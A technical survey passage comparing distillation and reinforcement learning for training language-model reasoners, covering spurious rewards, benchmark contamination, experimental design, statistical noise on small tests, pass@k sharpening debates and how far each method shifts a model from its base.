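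The **prompt template** must be held fixed because changing the prompt can raise a base model's score by as much as training does. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its MATH-500 score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of 19.4% from an irrelevant prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 base models. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after training may therefore come from the model learning to cope with the template.

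Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base and RL models the same prompt and sampling settings, with no worked examples. This is consistent but may understate what the base model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that an RL model should at least beat its base when the base gets a few worked examples in the prompt, since adding them requires no training. A distilled model and a zero-RL model may have trained with different templates, so it is safest to test each in its own template and both in a common one.

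The length limit at test time should be high enough that few answers reach it. Wu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, which suits models that answer briefly. DeepSeek's mathematics traces are longer than that on average, so a model distilled on them would often run out of tokens before answering. During training, a researcher can cap the teacher's traces at the RL arm's limit. This will tend to remove traces for hard questions, so the researcher should remove those questions from the RL arm too.

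**Final accuracy.** A model that solves more problems has fewer failed attempts to recover from, so it may backtrack less just because it is better at mathematics. Researchers can compare checkpoints with equal scores, or look only at questions that both arms answer correctly. Models with equal accuracy can still behave differently. In an example from *ReJump*, three models reached the same answer to an arithmetic puzzle in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to it, Grok 3 Mini Beta checked it before finishing, and DeepSeek-R1 explored several other routes. Matching scores usually means using a checkpoint from earlier in the stronger arm's training, so the final checkpoints are worth reporting too.

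### Base models that improve under random rewards

Even with all of this matched, the choice of base model can distort the result. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. After 300 steps, rewarding correct answers had raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding any answer that contained a formatted box, whatever its contents, raised it by 13.8. Rewarding particular wrong answers that the model had often given raised it by 24.1. Rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

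The effect mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally stayed about the same or got worse under the random and wrong rewards, although correct rewards clearly improved OLMo 2. Even the general Qwen2.5 models gained clearly only from the non-random rewards.

In a later revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward effect to GRPO's clipping. When rewards are random, an answer's average advantage is zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. With clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8 times the old value, the reverse holds. Both effects pull the token back towards its old probability. But a token that started at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would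 be a probability of 1.08, so clipping can only add an upward pull. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Python-style working rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. When the team removed the clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, and scores rose or fell by chance from run to run. The increase in Python does not fully explain the gains. When the team also required answers to avoid Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still improved results on MATH-500.

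Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorization. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any of the LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model.

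These explanations are compatible, because remembered solutions are among the things a model is already likely to write. Shao and colleagues' AIME results are also consistent with a role for memory. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, which was written after the models' training data ended, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memory and locates the switch to recall in particular layers, but it assumes part of its conclusion by treating questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasizes clipping and entropy instead. Its training questions come from datasets absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this doesn't rule out memory, because Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test questions. Wu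 and colleagues' experiment can't exclude a contribution from working in code, however, because their arithmetic questions differ from MATH in more ways than being new.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, so the correct-reward and random-reward runs seem to have improved in different ways. The 7.7-point difference between their gains (29.1 and 21.4) therefore does not measure how much mathematics the correct rewards taught. The random-reward run is more useful as a placebo. If a change in internal features or refusals appears there too, the information in the reward did not cause it. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as diagnostic controls, along with tests on several model families.

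Olmo 3's scores didn't improve under random rewards, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to clean training data. The result might also mean that Olmo 3 has no behavior as helpful as Qwen2.5-Math's use of code, or that Ai2's higher upper clipping limit weakened the bias. Whichever explanation is right, gains from RL on this base are easier to attribute to the reward.

A contaminated base can still bias the comparison when both arms share it, because distillation and RL may bring out remembered answers to different degrees. New test questions help, and *VAR-MATH* (2025) creates them by replacing the fixed values in AIME and AMC problems with variables. It tests the SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO models, among others, on these versions. But changing the numbers may not be enough. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed a problem's numbers but stopped using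 code when they retold it as a different story.

The MiMo and Olmo 3 base models saw reasoning-like text in pretraining, so their RL-Zero runs measure the effect of RL after a mild form of distillation. Starting RL from an earlier Olmo 3 checkpoint would be a purer test, though the model might then never learn to reason at length.

### A design with six arms

A comparison with only a distilled arm and an RL arm changes the learning algorithm, the training text and the source of knowledge all at once. Six arms from one base can separate most of these, provided that they share questions, prompts and length limits:

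- **Base:** the untouched model.
- **Zero-RL:** the base after RLVR.
- **Teacher-SFT:** the base after SFT on correct traces from a stronger teacher.
- **RL-trace SFT:** the base after SFT on correct traces sampled from the finished Zero-RL model.
- **On-policy distillation:** the base after training on its own answers, with the same teacher grading every token.
- **SFT+RL:** the Teacher-SFT model after a further stage of RLVR.

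| Comparison | What changes | What a difference identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Base and any trained arm | All of that arm's training | The total effect of the training |
| Zero-RL and Teacher-SFT | Algorithm, text and knowledge | The combined effect of the usual choice between methods |
| Zero-RL and RL-trace SFT | Mainly the algorithm | The effect of learning by reward rather than by imitation |
| Teacher-SFT and RL-trace SFT | The author of the traces | The effect of the teacher's knowledge, style and length |
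| Teacher-SFT and on-policy distillation | The author of the text and the loss | The effect of training on the model's own text, with the teacher fixed |
| Zero-RL and on-policy distillation | The feedback | The effect of a teacher's token-by-token grades rather than a verdict on the answer |
| Teacher-SFT and SFT+RL | The added RL stage | What RL contributes after distillation |
| Zero-RL and SFT+RL | The starting point for RL | What earlier distillation contributes |

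The remaining pairs change too many things to identify a single cause.

RL-trace SFT is the most informative addition, because it separates the learning algorithm from the data distribution. For any measured quantity $M$, such as accuracy or refusal rate, the usual comparison splits into two parts:

$$M_{\text{Teacher-SFT}} - M_{\text{Zero-RL}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{Teacher-SFT}} - M_{\text{RL-trace SFT}})}_{\text{training text}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{RL-trace SFT}} - M_{\text{Zero-RL}})}_{\text{learning algorithm}}$$

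Kim and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The base model scored 62.6% on MATH-500 and the RL model scored 74.8%. SFT of the base model on the RL model's correct answers raised its score to 74.2%, nearly all of the RL gain. SFT on the base model's own correct answers, up to eight per question, raised it to only 63.4%. The benefit therefore came from something in the RL model's answers, not from SFT on correct answers in general.

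The algorithm may still matter. RL had to produce those answers before anyone could imitate them, and two models with equal accuracy may still differ internally or in how they handle harmful requests. The control is also imperfect, because the imitating model sees only successes from the end of the RL run, while the RL model also learned from its failures and from answers that changed as it trained. Research on forgetting, including the paper *RL's Razor*, gives a reason to expect that training a model on its own text has an effect of its own.

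On-policy distillation tests that idea while keeping a teacher. A common form of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

where the student $\pi_\theta$ writes the answer $y$, and the teacher $\pi_T$ supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. If this arm behaves like Zero-RL, training on the model's own text is a likely reason. If it behaves like Teacher-SFT, the teacher's influence is. For a clean test, the Teacher-SFT arm would also have to learn from the teacher's full probabilities, since otherwise the two arms differ in the loss as well.

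The best-known comparison of on-policy distillation with RL comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). On-policy distillation brought an 8B model to 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU hours, while RL reached 67.6% in 17,920. Both runs started from a checkpoint that had already gone through off-policy distillation, so the result shows which method works better as a second stage after distillation, but not how either changes a base model. The accuracy gap amounts to only about two exam problems, so it is weaker evidence than the tenfold gap in GPU hours.

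*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) does start from base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, and includes an SFT arm. The SFT arm used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, while on-policy distillation used a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. These settings are sensible for comparing how well the methods work, but a study of mechanisms would need to vary batch size and learning rate separately.

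Ettinger and colleagues ran RL directly after SFT, as in the SFT+RL arm. After 1,000 steps, the model's average across ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 71.9. Instruction following improved by about five points, while the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell by about three. The SFT+RL arm also involves longer training than the others, so continuing SFT for a comparable period would show how much of a change comes from the extra training alone.

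### Small tests and single runs

Each AIME exam has 15 problems, and the two exams a year make a test of 30. One problem is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 30% and it answers each problem once, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 11.8 points. If all the problems were equally hard, two equally good models would differ by 10 points or more nearly half the time.

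Sampling more answers per problem removes only some of the error. Suppose a model solves half the problems in the wider pool 60% of the time and never solves the others. Its accuracy is again 30%, and one answer per problem again gives a standard error of 8.4 points. Averaging 64 answers per problem, as Alibaba does, reduces this only to about 5.5. The remaining error comes from which 30 problems the examiners chose, so only more problems can reduce it. When both arms take the same test, researchers can remove some of this error by computing the difference on each problem before averaging.

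*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Independent sampling on 30 problems can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, so the largest figures must include another source of variation or use a wider measure of spread.

Repeating a test reduces noise only if the answers vary between runs. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* reports AIME scores averaged over ten repetitions, but all twelve scores in its main table correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. That would be very unlikely if the answers had varied, so the model probably gave the same answers each time. If so, the 4B RL model's lead over the SFT model on AIME 2024 is eight problems to four, or about 1.3 standard errors. Its 8.6-point lead on MATH-500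 is stronger evidence, at about three standard errors.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on a small test also inflates that score. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* reports using AIME 2024 as a development set to select checkpoints, so its results on other benchmarks are better evidence.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs. A different random seed changes the order of the questions and, in RL, the answers the model learns from. Testing one checkpoint thousands of times measures that checkpoint precisely but provides little evidence about the method. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs of each method, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to 1.9.

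The same applies to measurements of features, refusals or faithfulness. Three seeds for each of the five trained arms would take fifteen runs, which is feasible for small models with the recipes that need less compute. Each RL-trace SFT run should use traces from a different Zero-RL run. If they all use traces from the same run, they will share its peculiarities, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

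## Which method reasons better from the same start, and why do studies disagree?

Distillation from a much stronger teacher usually produces a better reasoner than RL does from the same base model. When the teacher is only modestly stronger than the student, RL tends to score higher on single attempts, although distillation can still score higher when each model gets many attempts per question. Studies disagree largely because they use different teachers, base models, trace lengths and numbers of attempts.

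### Strong teachers

In DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, the RL arm trained on mathematics, programming and science questions, and the distilled arm was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Benchmark | RL | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

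The distilled model leads on every benchmark, though by less than three points on MATH-500, where both models score near the maximum. But it learned from R1, which scores 79.8% on AIME 2024, so it benefits indirectly from RL on a model about 20 times its size. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical way to make a small model reason well, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more RL. The comparison can't show which method would work better without a larger model to learn from.

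Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a similar result with far less data. (They are a different team from the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero.) They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one trace for each, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the traces for five passes. They even kept the roughly 134 traces that ended in a wrong answer. They then compared their model with three released zero-RL models built on the same base:

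| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens per AIME 2024 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 920 traces | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% | 93.8% | 13,975 |
| DAPO | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% | 68.0% | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% | 90.7% | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 27.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% | 89.2% | 1,182 |
| Base | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 1,148 |

HMMT is another high-school competition. The distillation run took under three hours on at most 16 GPUs. By the team's estimate, zero-RL at this size typically takes more than 48 hours on more than 64 GPUs. (The estimate leaves out the cost of training R1.)

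Hu and colleagues give the distilled model's AIME 2025 score as 50.0% in one table and 52.9% in another, but the model leads clearly with either score. DAPO's MATH-500 score is low partly because every answer in its training set is an integer. On one problem, the model worked out a fraction and then gave an integer as its final answer. Training on old AIME problems may have helped the distilled model on new ones, although Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set included some too. On GPQA Diamond, which is unlike the training data, the distilled model leads Open-Reasoner-Zero by only 2.3 points.

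The 920 traces probably taught the model little new mathematics. Hu and colleagues credit a more flexible style of reasoning, in which the model often changes its approach and reconsiders its own work. When they stopped it from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as DAPO's. The ban did not fully remove the behaviour, because the model sometimes used equivalent Chinese expressions instead. They also used GPT-4o to count these behaviours, and the counts were far higher for the distilled model than for the zero-RL models. But the counts are per answer, and on AIME 2024 the distilled model's answers are nearly 12 times as long as the SimpleRL-Zoo model's, so some of the difference would appear even if both models changed course equally often per thousand tokens.

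### A modest teacher

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. For each base model, both methods used the same SimpleRL-Zoo questions. The teacher was SimpleRL-Zoo's RL-trained Qwen2.5-14B, except for the smallest student, which learned from an RL-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher wrote one trace per question, and the student trained on each trace once. The scores below are averages over GSM8K and two tests drawn from MATH.

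| Base model | Before training | RL | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 64.7% | 36.6% | – |
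| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |

RL beats distillation on seven of the eight base models. Six of those leads are between one and five points, and a second training run might well reverse the smallest. The consistency across base models is stronger evidence than any single gap, but seven of the distilled models share a teacher, so any weakness in that teacher's traces would put distillation at a disadvantage in all seven comparisons.

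RL's 28-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B is hard to trust because Javaheri and colleagues measured 59.0% on MATH-500 for the released SimpleRL-Zoo model, while Zeng and colleagues, who trained it, reported 23.0%. If the model really scored about 23% on both MATH-based tests, the lead would shrink to about four points.

The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model that tends to write Python it can't run. RL reinforced this tendency, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. The comparison by Yue and colleagues, described below, uses the same base model, so distillation might have outperformed RL there even with a much weaker teacher than R1.

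Distillation followed by RL had the highest average score for all five base models that Javaheri and colleagues tested it on. It beat RL alone by 0.5 to 1.3 points on the Qwen models and by more than six on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2B. Distillation probably helps weak base models because they then produce more correct answers for RL to reinforce. The models given both methods also trained for longer, which could account for the small gains on Qwen.

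### How the teacher, the traces and the base affect the result

R1 went through RL at a scale that its students did not, so its traces can contain methods that a student would be unlikely to find in its own attempts. In Javaheri and colleagues' study, the main teacher was trained with the same RL recipe as the students in the RL arms and was only moderately larger than most of the students. Its traces therefore contain much less that the students wouldn't learn through RL anyway.

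The two kinds of teacher also write traces of very different lengths. In Javaheri and colleagues' own RL runs, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off no answers, and raising it to 8,192 made no difference. The students in that study learned to write short solutions, whereas the distilled model that Hu and colleagues trained learned to search at length, averaging nearly 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024. None of these studies varies the teacher's strength separately from the length of its traces, so it is unclear which matters more. Length can't be the whole explanation, since DAPO beat Open-Reasoner-Zero on AIME 2024 with shorter answers.

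The benefit of long reasoning depends on the test. The SimpleRL-Zoo 32B model trails the model distilled on 920 traces by less than five points on MATH-500 but by 34 points on AIME 2024. All the scores in Javaheri and colleagues' table come from GSM8K and MATH, so they can show little of the benefit of a long-reasoning teacher.

RL also needs a base model good enough to produce answers it can reward. DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model and saw no meaningful gain on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run of about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B produced a model that scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it before the first reasoning model came out, so it could not have learned from a reasoning model's traces.

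### Allowing many attempts

All of the scores so far, apart from the majority votes, measure accuracy on a single attempt, or pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing only $k$ answers per question gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

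for each question before averaging over the test. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct answer.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. For example, a model might answer two questions 128 times each. Before training, it gets the easy question right 64 times and the hard one 4 times. After training, it gets the easy question right 120 times and the hard one once.

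| | Easy question | Hard question | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64 of 128 | 4 of 128 | 26.6% | 97.0% |
| After training | 120 of 128 | 1 of 128 | 47.3% | 75.0% |

Pass@64 is practically 100% both times for the easy question, so the 56 extra correct answers add nothing. For the hard question, losing three correct answers lowers it from 94% to 50%. At large $k$, the score therefore depends almost entirely on questions the model rarely solves.

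Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models trained from it, Oat-Zero-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The distilled model scored clearly above the base at every $k$ they tested. RL-trained models generally started above their bases and fell behind as $k$ grew. On AIME 2024, the RL models trained with the Oat-Zero and DAPO recipes started nearly 30 points ahead, but their bases eventually overtook them.

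Javaheri and colleagues, who distilled from a modest teacher, plotted pass@k for three base models. On all three, RL gave the higher pass@1 and distillation gave the higher score at large $k$. Their results therefore agree with those of Yue and colleagues when a model gets many attempts, but not when it gets one.

They explain this through the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty that cross-entropy puts on missing any of the teacher's likely text leads the student to spread its probability widely, including over some wrong answers. For RL, they consider an objective with a bonus for entropy $H$:

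$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \beta H(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) + \beta \log Z, \qquad q(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $q$ is an imaginary teacher that gives every correct answer the same probability and every wrong answer a lower one, and $Z$ is a constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1. Maximizing the left side minimizes the divergence from the model to this teacher. This divergence adds only a limited penalty when the model leaves out some of the correct answers. If $q$ were spread evenly over four correct solutions and the model wrote only one of them, the divergence would be $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, but it would be infinite in the direction that distillation uses.

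This is a plausible account of the results at large $k$, but the GRPO objective given earlier has no entropy bonus. A model therefore earns the same full reward whether it always writes one correct solution or varies among many, and which solutions it keeps writing depends on what it samples during training. The argument is also not enough to predict which method wins at pass@1, because that depends in part on how often the real teacher is right.

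Pass@k also counts attempts regardless of their length. Eight answers from Qwen2.5-32B to an AIME 2024 problem take about 9,200 tokens, and one from DAPO takes about 7,900. With roughly equal numbers of tokens, the base model solves 46.9% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, and DAPO solves 50.6% in one. But someone using the base model would still have to recognize the correct answer among the eight.

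### Does distillation transfer knowledge or ways of reasoning?

A distilled model could do better at large $k$ because it learned new mathematics or because it learned to search more effectively. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base model. They had it answer each of 7,500 MATH training questions 256 times and discarded the questions it never got right. QwQ-32B wrote solutions to the rest, and they trained the base model on up to four correct solutions per question. They expected this to teach the model QwQ-32B's ways of reasoning without adding knowledge.

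This "reasoning-only" model scored 68% on MATH-500, up from 60%, but its advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's R1-distilled version of the same base stayed ahead of the base. On AIME 2025, the distilled model reached 70.0% at 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base. Doubling the base's attempts did not raise its score. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

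The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but limited. The AIME gap is four problems, and the two distilled models differ in much more than knowledge. DeepSeek used a different teacher and 800,000 samples, while the reasoning-only model had at most 30,000. A cleaner test would also include QwQ-32B's traces for questions the base never solved, keeping the total number of traces the same. Training on 920 traces also raised pass@8 on HMMT from 10.0% to 65.0%, which fits poorly with this view, although eight attempts are too few to tell whether the base would catch up with more.

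Kim and colleagues also argue that both RL and reasoning-only distillation make the model worse at the hardest questions. On MATH-500, the base model solved 18 questions between one and four times in 256 attempts. Three of these had no correct answers after RL, and seven had none after reasoning-only distillation. Chance could explain some of these losses, because a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 would get no correct answers in a new set of 256 attempts about 37% of the time, even without training. The three losses after RL are therefore weak evidence, but the seven after distillation are harder to attribute to chance.

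### Does RL only sharpen what the base can already do?

Researchers call training "sharpening" when it raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lower at large $k$. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR only sharpens models. In a controlled test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and held out 821 for testing.

| RL steps | pass@1, training | pass@1, test | pass@256, training | pass@256, test |
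|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by more than four. With 128 questions per step, the full run amounts to about 29 passes through the training set, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from overtraining on a small set of problems. The choice of algorithm also matters a little. Three of the six that the team compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's test pass@256.

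Yue and colleagues also found that the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the SimpleRL-Zoo model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. That many random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers removed the problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. They found valid reasoning for five of the six base-solved problems they could judge, and for four of the six that the RL model solved. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's success, though the sample is tiny.

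Their other evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. The RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, and they take this as a sign that the base could already have written them. But they tested only two problems, and a few crucial steps that the base would rarely take can barely raise the perplexity. If the base gives three tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.001 each instead of 1, perplexity rises by only about 2%, but the answer becomes a billion times less likely.

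Kim and colleagues disagree that RL only makes existing answers more frequent. In their experiment described earlier, the base model gained far more from imitating the RL model's correct answers than from imitating its own. They infer that RL produced better answers than the base model could. The RL model's answers may instead be more uniform, so that a student imitating them copies this narrower style. Their pass@256 results show neither expansion nor much loss in the range of problems the model can solve. On MATH-500, the score went from 97.2% to 97.0% for the 1.5B model and stayed at 95.8% for a 3B model, but these scores are so close to 100% that any expansion would be hard to see.

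Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to the sharpening claim in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint in three ways: RL alone, SFT on one reference solution per question, and SFT followed by RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone beat SFT and matched SFT followed by RL.

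RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the SFT-then-RL pipeline, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, then RL lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this sharpening comes from the earlier SFT. They suggest that a model already trained on solutions to the questions refines those solutions instead of exploring new ones.

These results don't settle the dispute, because they stop at 32 attempts, while the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often overtook the RL models only after tens or hundreds. But the two sets of results may be compatible. Yue and colleagues started mostly from Qwen2.5 base models, whose pretraining data is not public. If that data included many worked solutions, RL might affect those models much as it affects models that have gone through SFT.

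The pretraining experiment also shows that direct RL has limits. With about 23 reference solutions per question instead of one, SFT overtook RL at 8 and 32 attempts, so the variety of the traces matters as well as their quality. On the harder MATH problems, RL with the original pretraining mix did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the pretraining data let RL match SFT there. A 4B model trained on the original data, however, gained no more from RL than the 1B model did. For RL, pretraining on the subject may therefore matter more than model size.

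The results from the earliest checkpoints are less reliable. According to a companion post to an earlier version of the study, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team ran four random seeds on these checkpoints and reported the best. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad one had almost identical training rewards, but the bad one barely improved pass@1 on GSM8K and lowered pass@32.

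Yue and colleagues leave open the possibility that longer RL runs might expand what a model can solve even if short ones don't. Their controlled run lasted 450 steps. DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B was more than 20 times as long, but its comparison reports only single-attempt and majority-vote accuracy. Those scores can't show whether the model solved problems that its base would miss in hundreds of attempts.

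## How far does each method move a model from its base?

On most measures, supervised training on another model's text moves a model further from its base than RL does, and tends to damage more of the abilities the training didn't target. Much of this gap seems to come from the training text and the learning rate rather than from the algorithms themselves.

### Outputs and lost abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics questions in three ways. One model imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking on, another imitated solutions it wrote with thinking off, and the third was trained with GRPO. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

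| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(These averages come from the individual scores. The published average for the RL model on other reasoning is 60.0%, which its four scores don't support.)

Both SFT models improved at reasoning and got much worse at everything else, while the RL model improved in all three groups. But the SFT models probably lost less knowledge than their scores indicate. In HaluEval, one of the non-reasoning tests, the model judges whether a text contains a hallucination, so guessing should score about 50%. The base model scored 35.7% and the thinking-on SFT model scored only 2.3%, which suggests that the SFT model mostly failed to answer in the required format.

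Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a transferability index, the relative gain on other tasks divided by the relative gain in mathematics. For non-reasoning tasks, the index is −41 for the thinking-on model and −250 for the thinking-off model, even though the thinking-on model lost more on those tasks. The thinking-off model gained little in mathematics, and dividing by that small gain inflates its index, so the raw scores are a better guide.

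The team had each trained model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the thinking-off SFT model, so the RL model mostly wrote tokens that were already at or near the top of the base's list. In a resignation email, 14 of the RL model's tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 of the thinking-on SFT model's, many of which were words like "Wait" and "Hmm". The SFT count is higher partly because that model writes out its reasoning before the email, which makes its output longer.

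The results for the models' activations are less clear, because how far they moved didn't predict lost ability well here. The team projected the activations onto the two directions in which they varied most, averaged over layers, and measured the distance from the base. On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model had moved 36.9 units, the thinking-on SFT model 38.2 and the thinking-off SFT model 113.7. The thinking-on SFT model lost the most ability but moved barely further than the RL model, while the thinking-off SFT model moved about three times as far and lost less.

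### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each stage of training. RL, which in this paper includes DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. For R1-Zero the figure was 86%, despite its long training. The changes occurred in nearly every weight matrix and were almost full-rank, so a few directions could not summarize them. When the team repeated two RL runs but updated only the weights that RL had changed, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the model from the original run.

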